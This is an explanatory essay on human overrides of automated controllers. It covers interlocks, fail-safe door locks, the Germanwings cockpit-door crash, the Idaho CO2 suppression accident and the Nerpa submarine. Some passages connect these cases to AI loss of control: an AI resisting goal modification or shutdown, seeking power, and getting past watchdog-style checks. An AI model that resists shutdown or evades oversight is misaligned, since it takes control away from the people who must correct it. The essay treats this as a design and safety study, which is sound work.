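# Hardening infrastructure against people and protecting people from the system that controls it

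## Why human access is both a danger and a safeguard

Automatic controllers run much of the equipment that people depend on. They hold airliners at altitude, keep reactors within temperature limits, dose drinking water with chlorine and cool data centres. Owners have good reason to keep people away from the controls, since people make mistakes and a few intend harm. But a barrier that stops a saboteur also stops an engineer trying to correct a controller that is wrong, broken or hostile. Designers and regulators in many industries have had to decide who may get in, who may get out and who may switch the controller off.

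A controller here is the program, machine or person that sets a system's state from moment to moment. An override is a person's power to stop, reverse or replace a controller's action.

### Control loops and closed systems

In closed-loop control, a controller measures a system, compares the result with a target and acts on the difference without waiting for a person. A household thermostat does this when it measures a room's temperature and switches the heating on or off to keep the room near a target, say 20 °C. A heater on a timer is not closed-loop, because it runs for its set hour whether or not the room is cold.

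A water plant uses the same arrangement with more at stake. A sensor downstream of the dosing pump measures how much chlorine remains in the water, and the controller adjusts the pump's speed to hold the level at, say, one milligram per litre. Suppose the sensor sticks at a low reading. The controller speeds up the pump to correct a shortfall that does not exist, and because the reading stays low, it keeps increasing the speed. The feedback that normally keeps the chlorine level steady now causes an overdose, even though every part except the sensor is working as designed.

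Operational technology means the computers and devices that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and generators. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, also includes transport systems, building automation and electronic door access, and acknowledges that safety and efficiency sometimes conflict with security in the design of these systems.

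The thermostat's owner can open a window or turn the boiler off at the wall. Residents of a town with one water supply cannot walk into the plant or switch to another supply. The town's supply is a closed system, which here means a place or service whose conditions a controller maintains and which the people who depend on it cannot quickly enter, leave or replace. (The term has other meanings in physics and control theory.) How quickly people need to act depends on the failure. They can switch to bottled water if the supply tastes bad, but that won't protect them from a poison that harms them before anyone notices. The same supply can therefore be open with respect to one failure and closed with respect to another.

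### Who can harm whom

Hardening a system means making it more difficult for people to enter, alter or stop, and the case for it is strong. An operator might type a dose with the decimal point in the wrong place, or a sacked employee might open a valve. An outsider can log in with a stolen password, and the plant's computers cannot distinguish the intruder from staff. NIST lists hostile governments, disgruntled employees, intruders and ordinary human error among the threats, and recommends restricting both network and physical access. It also advises staff to leave the key switches on industrial controllers in the "Run" position except while they are reprogramming them. Such a switch is an interlock, a device or rule that blocks an action unless set conditions are met.

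The controller can also harm the people it serves. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses a hazard analysis from safety engineering to examine where control can fail: in the algorithm, the controller's model of the process, the process itself, the sensors, the actuators that carry out commands, and the delays between them. The stuck chlorine sensor is one such failure. A wrong target is another, and in some respects a worse one, because the plant's readings look normal while it keeps the water at a harmful level.

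If an attacker takes over the controller, hardening measures such as the locked gate and the cancelled passwords protect the attacker from the staff. NIST warns that intruders may also feed operators false readings to disguise what they have changed.

The remaining possibility is a controller that pursues goals of its own. This is a concern with AI systems rather than simple controllers such as thermostats, because an AI system's objectives come out of training and may differ from what its makers wanted. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Barrett and colleagues quote, defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists resistance to goal modification and power-seeking among the possible sources. Barrett and colleagues' own method covers this risk least well. They exclude the alignment of an AI system's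 goals from it, and call its application to far more capable systems an open question.

A stuck sensor, an attacker and a program with its own goals may cause failures that look identical at the tap. The sensor won't obstruct repairs, but an attacker will, and the program might. An override that works well against faults can therefore fail against an attacker or such a program.

### The door lock

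The designer of an electric lock faces most of this trade-off when deciding what the lock should do if the power fails. A fail-safe lock unlocks so that people can get out, while a fail-secure lock stays locked to keep intruders out.

In practice, a door can keep people out without trapping those inside, because its two sides can work differently. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) bulletin *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020) applies both terms to the outside of the door. During a power cut, a fail-secure door can stay locked from the corridor while anyone inside leaves by pushing a bar. NIH therefore recommends fail-secure locks for most doors and generally requires them for hazardous areas such as biocontainment laboratories, provided that the doors still meet the rules on exit. Fail-safe locks belong where people may need to get in fast. *Fail safe vs. fail secure*,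 an article in the trade magazine The Construction Specifier, gives the example of stairwell doors that are locked from the stair side while the power is on. A fire alarm can cut the power to the locks so that people on the stairs can return to a floor.

Building codes rank escape above security. *Design and Construction Requirements for Exit Routes*, from the US workplace regulator OSHA, requires that employees can always open an exit door from inside without keys, tools or special knowledge, and bans any device whose failure could restrict escape. The International Code Council's *2021 International Building Code* (2021) has nearly the same wording. ASIS International's *Don't Lock in Fire Code Violations* (2005), written for security managers, explains that owners may lock people out but may not hinder them from leaving.

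A letter from OSHA shows that regulators read this rule strictly. A company had fitted its research building with an electronic device that people had to press before the panic bar would work. Hillenbrand (1981), replying for OSHA, ruled that the device broke the rule because employees in a smoke-filled room might not find it. A relay that only alerted a security guard when the door was opened was acceptable.

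Under the UK government's guidance for England, *Approved Document B Volume 2* (2019), electric locks on escape routes should unlock when the fire alarm operates, when power fails or the system develops an error, and when somebody uses a manual override on the side from which people escape. HSE's *2026 ADB Volume 2 proposed text* (2026), a draft revision issued for consultation, keeps that rule unchanged.

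ANSI's *Locked Doors* recalls the 146 garment workers who died in New York's Triangle factory fire of 1911. In the post, Gregory Harrington, an engineer at the US fire-code body NFPA, writes that security does not take precedence over life safety and that the two "must be balanced". The exceptions still put life safety first, because anyone who locks people in must provide other protections. OSHA allows locked exits only in prisons and mental facilities, with supervisors continuously on duty and a plan for getting the occupants out. UCSF's *Fire Prevention Design Bulletin 0002* adds that such buildings must meet higher construction standards to compensate. ANSI notes that hospitals may lock newborn nurseries to prevent abduction if staff can release the locks quickly and the sprinklers and smoke detectors also release them.

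A mechanical panic bar on a door is an independent override, one whose power, communications and permissions do not depend on the controller it stops. The button in the 1981 letter was not independent, because it relied on the lock system it was supposed to defeat. A lock behind breakable glass gives emergency access, a way around normal access limits that people reserve for emergencies and that leaves a record of its use, in this case the broken glass. London Fire Brigade's *Security Doors and Other Security Measures for Premises* (2022) permits such locks on some fire exits, but not on doors that the public or more than ten employees are likely to use.

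The door is an easy case in one respect, because being unlocked is a safe state for the people inside. Many systems have no state that is safe for everybody. A reinforced cockpit door has to keep hijackers out and let a captain back in, and on Germanwings flight 9525 it kept the captain out. Other systems have a safe state but need time to reach it, so cutting the power can be a poor way to override them. In the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), the safety engineer John McDermid contrasts a stock exchange, where an automatic switch can suspend trading, with a driverless car that needs tens of seconds to pull over and a ship that may need several days to reach port.

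### Sharing the power to stop

Someone has to hold the override, and that person will sometimes stop the controller when it is right or fail to stop it when it is wrong. Suppose each key holder has a 1% chance of wrongly stopping the system and a 10% chance of missing a needed stop, independently of the others.

Suppose each person who can stop the system independently makes a wrongful stop 1% of the time and misses a needed stop 10% of the time. If either of two people can stop it alone, wrongful stops rise to 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%, and missed stops fall to 0.1² = 1%. If both must agree, wrongful stops fall to 0.01² = 0.01%, but missed stops rise to 1 − 0.9² = 19%. If a stop requires any two of three people to agree, wrongful stops fall to 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%, and missed stops fall to 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. Of these arrangements, only two out of three reduces both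 errors compared with a single person.

Which rule is best depends on how often the controller goes wrong and how much harm each kind of error does. If 100 out of 100,000 occasions call for a stop, a lone key holder makes 999 wrongful stops and misses 10 necessary ones. The either-of-two rule gives about 1,988 wrongful stops and 1 missed stop, the both-must-agree rule about 10 and 19, and the two-out-of-three rule about 30 and 3. For a chlorine pump that restarts in a minute, 1,988 needless stops may be acceptable in order to catch nine more overdoses than a lone key holder would, but that many would be absurd for an aircraft engine.

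All of this assumes that key holders are independent, but real ones are not. They watch the same screen, took the same course, follow the same written procedure and may defer to the same supervisor. A stuck chlorine sensor misleads everyone in the control room. The right-hand columns below show what happens if half of each person's errors come from a cause that misleads them all at once.

| Who can stop the controller | Wrongful stops, independent | Missed stops, independent | Wrongful stops, half shared | Missed stops, half shared |
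|---|---|---|---|---|
| One key holder | 1% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Either of two | 1.99% | 1% | 1.5% | 5.3% |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 19% | 0.5% | 14.7% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 2.8% | 0.51% | 5.8% |

When people's errors share causes, every arrangement performs more like a single key holder. The protection against wrongful stops that comes from requiring both people to agree shrinks by a factor of fifty. Adding a third person at the same screen, with any one of the three able to stop the system, reduces missed stops only from 5.3% to 5.0%. A second person with a hand-held test kit at the far end of the pipe would reduce them far more.

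In the University of York piece, McDermid argues that people can override a system only if they have the time, knowledge and skill to do so, and that the knowledge should reach them independently of the system. Otherwise their control may be illusory, and they end up clicking "OK" on whatever appears.

### What automation leaves for people to do

The 10% in that arithmetic can also change. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, gave the classic account of why it should get worse as automation improves. A designer who regards operators as unreliable automates as much as possible. The operators are left with the tasks nobody could work out how to automate, plus watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

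People are poor at monitoring automated systems. Laboratory studies of vigilance found that when almost nothing happens, even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a source for more than about half an hour. Alarms can replace human monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. A good automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for each small drift until the drift is too large to correct. If the designer installed a computer because it decides faster and on more variables than a person can, no person can check its decisions as they happen.

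Operators also do badly when they have to take over from automation. Skill at the controls decays without use, so a once-expert operator who has spent years monitoring may overcorrect and make the plant oscillate. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time, and the plant is already behaving abnormally. The operator therefore needs more skill than average despite having had less practice. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely step in, may need the most spending on training.

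Her paper is short and largely conceptual, and it draws on a mixed set of experiments. In one, people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. She does not oppose automation itself. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, she wants a reliable automatic response, and if nobody can build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she would not build the plant. For slower failures, she suggests simulator practice or a short period of manual control in every shift. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends her point beyond automation, arguing that engineers tend to treat variation in human performance as a liability, although their own procedures and designs would seldom work without it.

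Bainbridge's argument matters for hardening because restricted access and lost skill reinforce each other. Operators who never touch the controls lose the skill to use them. Their clumsiness then becomes a sensible reason to restrict them further, so they practise even less. This is a case of entrenchment, in which a controller becomes harder to overrule or replace, whether or not anyone intended it. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual. The managers presumably saw this as indiscipline, but it was also the only practice the operators were getting.

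### Override, oversight and accountability

People who ask for "human control" of a machine may want any of three separate things. Override is the power to stop, reverse or replace what the controller does. Oversight is the ability to see what it does. Accountability means someone must answer for it.

Oversight, an override and the machine's compliance can each exist without the others. The relay that Hillenbrand allowed signals a guard when the door opens, which gives the guard oversight but no power over the door. An operator with a working stop button and a frozen display has an override but no oversight, and will press the button more or less at random. In one formal model of deference, whether the machine then complies depends on its uncertainty about what people want. An override can also lapse while the button still works. Barrett and colleagues report a distinction between active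 loss of control, in which an AI system undermines the people in charge of it, and passive loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Bainbridge's bored operators are close to passive loss.

People often remain accountable for a system after they have lost the ability to inspect or stop it. When events move too fast for anyone to intervene, the last human decision is to switch the system on, and McDermid proposes that a regulator or other responsible person approve the safety case first. But blame tends to fall on whoever was in the room rather than on those who made that decision. A shift supervisor who signs the log of a water plant she can neither inspect nor stop is accountable for it on paper, and her signature may reassure others without protecting the people who drink the water.

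## The locked cockpit door of Germanwings flight 9525

On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525, alone in the cockpit of an Airbus A320, set the autopilot to descend into the French Alps. He kept the captain locked out until the aircraft hit the ground, killing all 150 people on board. The controller in this case was human, and the autopilot and door both worked as designed.

### How the lock works

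After hijackers seized four airliners on 11 September 2001, the US government assembled a team of aircraft designers, airlines, pilots and flight attendants, who agreed that cockpit doors needed strengthening immediately. They judged that the safety risks of a stronger door were small compared with the risk of another intrusion, according to BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the French investigators' final report on the crash. International rules adopted afterwards require the doors of large passenger aircraft to resist small-arms fire, grenade shrapnel and forced entry, and either pilot must be able to lock and unlock them from the pilot's station. Regulators later added provisions for sudden loss of cabin pressure, for crashes and for pilots who collapse.

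On the A320, electric catches hold the door shut. The cabin side has a keypad, and the pilots have a switch between them with positions marked UNLOCK, NORM and LOCK. Someone who wants to come in enters the normal code, which sounds a buzzer in the cockpit for one second. The pilots check a camera picture of the area outside and hold the switch at UNLOCK to open the door. If they do nothing, it stays locked. Selecting LOCK disables the keypad for five minutes, and the pilots can renew this period as often as they like.

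An emergency code can open the door if the pilot inside has collapsed. Entering the code sounds the buzzer for 15 seconds, and if nobody in the cockpit touches the switch in that time, the door unlocks for five seconds. A pilot can cancel the request by selecting LOCK. The lock also releases if it loses power.

If the pilot inside does not respond within 15 seconds, the door opens, on the assumption that he is unconscious. If he uses the switch to keep it locked, it stays shut, on the assumption that he is alert and has seen a hijacker on the camera. This design does not account for an alert pilot who is himself the danger. The code gives emergency access, but the pilot inside can veto it, so it is not an independent override.

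### The descent

The captain left the cockpit about three minutes after the aircraft reached its cruising altitude of 38,000 feet. The times below come from the BEA's account and are in UTC, one hour behind local time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:30:00 | The captain acknowledges a routing instruction, the last radio message from the aircraft |
| 09:30:24 | The cockpit door opens, then closes behind the captain |
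| 09:30:53 | The selected altitude changes from 38,000 feet to 100 feet, the lowest available setting, and the descent begins |
| 09:33:47 | A controller in Marseille asks what altitude the crew are cleared for and gets no answer |
| 09:34:31 | The door buzzer sounds for one second |
| 09:35:04 | The first of four calls comes from the cabin interphone |
| 09:35:32 | Knocking on the door begins |
| 09:37:13 | A muffled voice asks for the door to be opened |
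| 09:39:30 | The first of five violent blows lands on the door |
| 09:40:41 | The ground-proximity alarm starts |
| 09:41:06 | The aircraft hits the mountain |

The people outside the cockpit had six and a half minutes between the buzzer and the impact. The Marseille control centre called the aircraft eleven times on three frequencies, and French air defence called three times. A fighter jet took off at 09:48, after the plane had crashed.

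What happened at the keypad is uncertain. Investigators flew a similar A320 to record the sounds of the lock, but they could not positively identify the sound of the door switch on the recording from flight 9525. That recording also has no 15-second emergency signal, so either nobody dialled the emergency code or the co-pilot had already disabled the keypad. If he selected LOCK as the buzzer sounded, the keypad would have stayed disabled until 09:39:31. That would have left 95 seconds before impact to dial the emergency code and wait for the door to unlock, and he could have cancelled that request too.

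The aircraft's radar signal included the selected altitude, but French controllers' screens did not yet display it. If the screens had shown the 100-foot setting on flight 9525, controllers might have understood the danger almost three minutes before their first unanswered call, though they still could not have overridden the cockpit controls. On the flight to Barcelona that morning, the co-pilot had also selected 100 feet several times while the captain was out of the cockpit. Air traffic control had already ordered a descent, the settings did not alter the flight path, and he changed them back. BEA thinks this may have been a rehearsal.

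### Why the investigators left the door alone

According to the BEA, those who wrote the cockpit door rules assumed that threats would come from outside the cockpit and did not fully consider threats from inside it. Its report states that a door "cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides".

The investigators considered several designs that would let a pilot in against the wishes of whoever was inside. One used the crew's stored fingerprints. Another gave the departing pilot a key, normally kept in the cockpit, that opened the door from the cabin. They also considered moving the reinforced door behind the lavatory, so that pilots could use the toilet without leaving the secure area. They rejected all of these because each weakened security or added cost with little or no security benefit, and because they regarded hijacking as the greater threat. BEA made eleven safety recommendations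 on matters such as psychiatric follow-up, medical confidentiality and the income pilots lose when unfit to fly, but none about the door.

The objection to the fingerprint and the key seems sound, since a hijacker who seizes the captain could use either. It does not apply to moving the door, which had different drawbacks: the cost and the loss of a lavatory for passengers. The BEA did not quantify the two threats, so its ranking of them is a judgement, though a defensible one so soon after a decade of work to prevent another 11 September.

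Earlier cases support arguments both against and for the locked door. In 2013 the captain of a LAM Mozambique flight was alone in the cockpit when somebody selected altitudes that took the aircraft into the ground, killing 33 people. The recorder had picked up repeated knocking. In 2012 a locked door protected a JetBlue flight after its captain became incoherent, left the cockpit and tried to use his code to get back in. Passengers restrained him while the first officer diverted to Texas with the help of an off-duty captain.

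The captains of the JetBlue and Germanwings flights were both authorised to enter the cockpit, and each stood at the keypad while a colleague refused to let him in. The JetBlue captain had to be kept out and the Germanwings captain had to get in, but no system based on a code or key could have distinguished the two situations.

The JetBlue crew used a manual lock, which many aircraft carry in case the electric one fails. EASA's *Task Force on Measures Following the Accident of Germanwings Flight 9525*, a July 2015 report from the European Union's aviation safety agency, estimated from ten airlines' data that crews use it on only 1 in every 250,000 flights. The lock does not meet the rules on sudden decompression, or on crashes that jam the door and incapacitate the pilots, but regulators accept it because such events are improbable. The task force acknowledged that nobody had fully assessed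 its misuse from inside the cockpit. The low rate of use does little to reduce that risk, because a pilot intent on a crash needs the lock only once. The task force still recommended no immediate change to either lock, partly because it expected a second person in the cockpit to reduce the risk.

### A second person in the cockpit

Three days after the crash, EASA recommended that a flight attendant or another authorised person stay in the cockpit whenever one pilot leaves. That person does not sit in the pilot's seat. The A320's door has a mechanical handle on the cockpit side, so an attendant can let the captain back in without using the pilot's switch. BEA also thought that another person's presence might interrupt the narrowed thinking common in suicidal people.

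A second person in the cockpit can still fail to stop a determined pilot. In 1994 a Royal Air Maroc captain flew his aircraft into the ground, and the co-pilot beside him could not counter his actions. In 1999 an EgyptAir captain got back into the cockpit during a dive and pulled the nose up while the relief co-pilot kept pushing it down. The crash killed 217 people, and the BEA notes that the reasons for the co-pilot's actions remain undetermined. In both cases the person trying to intervene was a trained pilot. A flight attendant would presumably find it harder to take back the controls, but might be able to bring help by opening the door.

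The rule also puts more people within reach of the controls. A hostile attendant would gain the access that the reinforced door was built to prevent, and any attendant might distract the pilot or be needed in the cabin. Many airlines had followed the practice for years, and the 2015 task force had heard of no incident caused by it. The task force recommended keeping the rule and reviewing it after a year.

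Most people who answered EASA's survey disliked the recommendation. The agency's *Summary of survey results* (2016) drew on 3,784 participants, and individual pilots provided 86% of the answers. To keep them from dominating the result, EASA also analysed a selection of 268 answers from airlines, authorities, unions and others. Of these, 165 did not find the measure effective and appropriate, 81 did and 22 had no opinion. Harm to security came first among the added risks respondents named. The survey measured opinion rather than incidents, and EASA warned that it might not represent the industry. EASA relaxed the recommendation in July 2016. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that each airline could now decide whether to follow it after doing its own risk assessment.

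Lufthansa was among the airlines that dropped the requirement for a cabin crew member to stay in the cockpit. In 2024 the first officer of one of its A321s fell ill while the captain was out, and the aircraft cruised on autopilot for about ten minutes without proper supervision, according to AirlineGeeks' *A321 Flew 10 Minutes With No Pilot Supervision* (2025). The captain tried the normal code several times, then the intercom and finally the emergency code. The first officer opened the door himself before the emergency code's delay ran out, according to *A321, en-route, northeast of Madrid Spain, 2024*. He had been alone for eleven minutes, including about three after the captain first tried to get in. The emergency code suits this kind of failure because a sick pilot does not cancel it, but crews lose time by trying everything else first. Spanish investigators sent EASA a safety recommendation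 on the benefit of having a second authorised person in the cockpit.

In May 2026 the agency returned to its original advice. EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) names having two authorised people in the cockpit at all times as the preferred approach, but still does not require it. It reports that the practice has not introduced safety risks that outweigh the danger of a pilot being locked out, including in countries that require it, such as the United States, China and Japan. The second person should have more than a year's experience as cabin crew with the airline, receive training and operate the door until the pilot returns. Senior cabin crew should stay in the cabin. The advice does not cover flights with fewer than two cabin crew or cockpits without a spare seat. A national authority can accept other measures if an airline shows they are equally safe.

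EASA's stated aim for the rule is to deal with a pilot who becomes incapacitated while alone in the cockpit. The rule is better supported for this purpose than for preventing deliberate crashes, because a trained attendant can notice a collapse at once and open the door. Deliberate crashes are so rare that ten years without one would be little evidence that the rule prevents them.

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed leaving one pilot in the cockpit for long stretches of the cruise while the other sleeps. Unless a third person took the empty seat, the pilot flying would be alone for much longer than during a lavatory break. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) assessed the proposal's risks in *eMCO-SiPO Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, a report for EASA.

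### More barriers against the cabin

EASA's *Impact of Security Measures on Safety*, which outside consultants completed in September 2025, found that reinforced doors had repeatedly contributed to accidents and incidents in which crew members locked themselves in. New US equipment rules still focus on intruders from the cabin. In 2023 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted a rule requiring new airliners to have a secondary barrier, which protects the cockpit while its door is open. For now, crews often block the galley with a trolley, according to Runway Girl Network's *US airlines get more time to install secondary cockpit barriers*.

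The FAA moved the deadline from August 2025 to August 2026 after airlines complained that the agency had not certified any manufacturer's barrier, according to AirlineGeeks' *FAA Grants Delay for Secondary Flight Deck Barrier Rule*. Horizon Air then asked for another 12 months because the certified barrier for its Embraer jets did not fit its galleys, FlightGlobal reported. JetBlue asked for an extension until 31 July 2027 for its Airbus A220s, according to Walsh's *JetBlue Seeks FAA Extension Over A220 Cockpit Barrier Delay*.

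In August 2026 the pilots' union ALPA urged the FAA to require secondary cockpit barriers on aircraft already in service too (Kirby 2026, *ALPA urges FAA to require secondary cockpit barrier retrofits*). US law already requires the agency to issue such a rule, but the three-year deadline starts only when the FAA reports to Congress on an expert committee's findings (Cleared to Dream, *Flight Deck Barriers Are Critical for Security*).

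The BEA examined one airline's secondary barrier, a panel that closes off the lavatory and forward galley while a pilot is out of the cockpit, and concluded that it would not have prevented the Germanwings crash.

### An autopilot that nobody on board can switch off

Boeing obtained a US patent in 2006 for a system that would take control away from everyone on board. A pilot, a remote operator or a sensor that detects force on the cockpit door could activate it. The system could then disconnect the cockpit controls and draw power through a circuit that no one on board could interrupt. It would fly the aircraft on stored instructions or commands from the ground. A hijacker would gain nothing by threatening the pilots, because the pilots could no longer control the aircraft. No airline is known to use the system.

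On flight 9525, a remote operator who became suspicious at the first unanswered call would have had about seven minutes to take over. A door sensor might have reacted only to the violent blows, which began 96 seconds before impact. The system might have saved the flight if the remote operator had been competent, honest and quick.

If an airliner could be controlled remotely, the remote operator could intend harm, as the co-pilot did, or misread a radio failure as a hijacking. An intruder who broke into the radio link could also pose as the operator. Flight software already overrules pilots in some situations, but this design would also stop them from disconnecting it, so they might see a mountain ahead and be unable to avoid it. Requiring two remote operators to agree would prevent some wrongful takeovers, but more necessary ones would be missed.

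SAFEE, an EU research project on aircraft security, also had to divide authority between air and ground. According to CORDIS, the EU's research database, its concept recognised the aircraft's commander as the most important decision-maker on board and gave the government the final say on the ground. This leaves open who should prevail when a commander believes the government is wrong.

Some parts of the Germanwings case, such as medical checks, sick pay and the calming effect of company, have no obvious equivalent for a program. The weakness of the lock does, because a program that can reject or postpone a shutdown command has the equivalent of the co-pilot's LOCK switch. The 15-second test also resembles a watchdog timer, which restarts a computer that stops sending a regular signal. The timer detects a program that has frozen, but not one that is running normally towards the wrong target,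 because that program keeps sending the signal.

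## Gas fire suppression in sealed rooms

Water can ruin electrical equipment and works poorly on burning fuel, so engine rooms, server rooms and submarines often use gas to fight fires. When a detector registers a fire, a controller or a crew member sounds an alarm, closes the room and floods it with gas. Like the cockpit door, this equipment can endanger the people it protects. If the gas is carbon dioxide, the concentration that stops the fire also kills anyone still inside.

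### How the gas puts out a fire

A flame lasts only while the burning gases stay hot enough to keep reacting. Carbon dioxide puts it out mainly by absorbing heat and, to a lesser extent, by diluting the fuel and oxygen, according to *Carbon Dioxide as a Fire Suppressant*, a 2000 review by the US Environmental Protection Agency. The gas does not conduct electricity, leaves no residue and flows around obstacles. It has to stay in the room long enough to work, so the doors must stay shut.

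In theory, a methane fire goes out at about 25% carbon dioxide. Designers add a safety margin that raises this to 34%, the usual minimum for flooding a room. Ethylene needs 49% and hydrogen 75%, and concentrations much lower than any of these can kill people.

| Carbon dioxide in the air | Effect on people |
|---|---|
| 4–7% | Headache, difficulty breathing, disturbed sight and hearing |
| 7–10% | Unconsciousness within a few minutes to an hour |
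| 10–15% | Unconsciousness and severe muscle twitching within several minutes |
| Above 17% | Convulsions, coma and death within a minute |

At the concentrations used to fight fires, carbon dioxide acts directly on the body. A few breaths can leave a person unable to walk to the door, so people can be trapped even if the door is unlocked. Lack of oxygen is not the main reason they collapse so quickly, because air mixed with 17% carbon dioxide still holds about as much oxygen as the air in Denver.

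Many owners used to avoid this problem with Halon 1301, a gas that interferes with the chemistry of the flame and is safer to breathe than carbon dioxide at the concentration needed to put out a fire. Halon destroys ozone, so developed countries ended production for most uses in 1994. The EPA wrote its review partly because it feared that people accustomed to halon would switch to carbon dioxide without realising how much more dangerous it was.

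### Counting the accidents

The EPA found records of 51 incidents between 1975 and the late 1990s in which carbon dioxide systems killed 72 people and injured 145. It lists a cause for 35 of them. Seventeen happened during maintenance, nine during work on the gas system itself and eight during work on something nearby. Four more happened during testing or training. The EPA says most of the reported incidents occurred during maintenance, which slightly overstates what its list shows.

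Alarms and delays are designed for a fire, when the controller runs its full sequence, but a maintenance accident can bypass that sequence. On one US Navy supply ship, a man working on an overhead light lost his footing and stepped on the valve that released the gas. On the USS Sumter, sailors servicing the system in a paint locker had skipped three of the four preparatory steps on their instruction card.

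The real toll is probably higher than the 72 deaths listed in the final EPA review. Skaggs (1998) counted 56 deaths since 1975, and a draft of the review listed 63 a few months later. Records of deaths in fires seldom show whether the gas or the fire was responsible. The review also left out discharges that hurt nobody, and one aluminium company averaged about 600 discharges a year. The review's figures therefore cannot be used to calculate the risk per discharge or the number of lives the gas saved.

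Germany had many automatic systems, some in occupied rooms, yet the EPA found only one reported accident there outside a fire. The agency suggests that certified installers, independent approval and yearly inspections may explain the low number.

### Idaho, 1998

On 28 July 1998, thirteen workers were preparing electrical switchgear for maintenance in Building 648 at the US government's nuclear laboratory site in Idaho. A shed outside held about 2.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide in 55 cylinders. At the briefing that afternoon, an operator asked whether they needed to remove the control heads, the electrically operated devices that open the cylinders. The operator was told that disabling the fire suppression system at its control panel would prevent any discharge, according to the Department of Energy's *Type A Accident Investigation Board Report*.

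Somebody disabled the panel at 17:44. Shortly after 18:00, operators began opening eight circuit breakers about ten seconds apart, which cut the building's normal power. Within seconds of the last breaker opening, gas poured from the ceiling without an alarm and filled the room with white fog. Investigators put the gas concentration at about 50%. Most of the crew ran towards a door that was open only because cables for the temporary lights passed through it. Eight people got out. Five collapsed inside, including a man who could not find an exit and put his hand through a wired-glass window next to one.

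The rescuers had no breathing apparatus at hand because the site had moved it to a central store in 1993. The maintenance work had also cut the power to that store, so the garage door would not open. Some rescuers held their breath and went in anyway. They and others outside saved three men before the fire crew brought out the last two, but one electrician died.

The contractor that ran the site traced the discharge to a defect in the control panel, described in the Idaho National Engineering and Environmental Laboratory's *Review of the Code Compliance, Design, and Installation* (1999). When mains power failed, the voltage at the panel's microprocessor briefly dropped too low before the standby battery took over. During that gap the processor produced random signals, some of which matched the command to release gas, and the output circuits still had enough power to carry it out.

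In more than 1,000 test power cuts, panels of this type fired the control heads just over 30 times, or about 3%. At that rate, a panel has a 74% chance of getting through ten power cuts without a discharge. The panel in Building 648 had done that in the previous 16 months, so its clean record was weak evidence that it was safe.

The system also had two delays. The panel was supposed to sound the alarm and wait 30 seconds before opening the cylinders, and a mechanical device in the pipework then held the gas back for another 25 seconds. The false signal bypassed the first delay. The second probably worked, since investigators concluded that an earlier breaker in the sequence had triggered the release, but the workers did not know they had that time. The original 1971 design included pressure switches that would have sounded the alarm as gas entered the pipes, but somebody removed them from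 the design before installation. Nobody could abort a discharge once it had started.

Several people could have prevented the accident. A 1982 site procedure required workers to remove the control heads before maintenance that might release the gas, but the planners did not use it. In 1997, the panel's manufacturer revised its manuals to rule out the type of external battery charger that exposed the defect. It did not tell the laboratory, which had installed such a charger because an earlier manual instructed it to.

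The Department of Energy investigators found that physically locking out the gas would have prevented the accident, and they blamed managers for tolerating informal planning. The contractor replied that no rule required a lockout, because nobody was working on the gas system and the crew were familiar with it. Their familiarity seems doubtful, because workers interviewed by the investigators variously described the alarm as a buzzer, a bell and a siren. Even if they had known the system well, that could not have protected them from a discharge without warning.

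### The Nerpa, 2008

The Russian nuclear submarine Nerpa was on trials in the Sea of Japan on 8 November 2008 when its fire system flooded forward compartments with a halon-type gas, suffocating 20 men, 17 of them shipyard workers. Prosecutors said somebody had touched the release controls, which nobody had done in Idaho. There were 208 people on board, almost three times the normal crew, according to RIA Novosti's *Jury Clears Two Men in Nerpa Submarine Disaster Retrial* (2013).

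Suspicion fell on a crewman, Dmitry Grobov. Altair's *Marynarz winien awarii na Nerpie?* (2008), a Polish defence magazine article, cited sources close to the military prosecutors who said he had altered the settings at a local control panel so that 30 °C registered as 78 °C. The panels needed access codes, but somebody had pencilled the codes on them for the trials. Russian newspapers added that the panel then prompted him to confirm the gas release, and he did. Digges (2008), writing for the environmental group Bellona, pointed out that this account did not answer many questions raised by survivors' interviews.

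If the prosecutors were right, the controller responded correctly to a false reading, as did the one at the water plant with the stuck chlorine sensor. Grobov could have stopped the release by refusing permission. An officer in the central command post might also have stopped it, if the system had required that officer's approval. Koroliuk, a veteran submariner, argues in *Nerpa vs Chakra* (2011) that it required no such approval, because new software could release the gas automatically, whereas earlier submarines left that decision to people. He also believes that the alarm sounded only after gas had entered the compartment. His article is partly speculative, and it repeats a defence lawyer's claim that the tanks held a cheap, poisonous substitute for the proper gas.

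Prosecutors charged Grobov with negligence and the captain, Dmitry Lavrentyev, with abuse of authority for failing to train the crew properly. A jury acquitted both in September 2011. The Moscow Times' *Sailors Cleared in Nerpa Submarine Disaster* (2013) reports that the Supreme Court's military board overturned that verdict in May 2012 and that a second jury acquitted them in April 2013. TASS reported that the second jury was unanimous and that prosecutors planned to appeal. The jurors found that the prosecution had not proved its case, which leaves open whether a person or a fault released the gas.

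### Alarms, delays and valves

A warning alarm does not reduce fire protection unless the system holds back the gas until people respond. The alarm needs a trigger that works even when the controller fails. In Idaho, the alarm depended on the panel registering a fire, whereas a pressure switch in the pipe would have responded to the gas itself. People also need to recognise the alarm and know the way out beforehand, because noise and fog make escape much harder once the gas is flowing.

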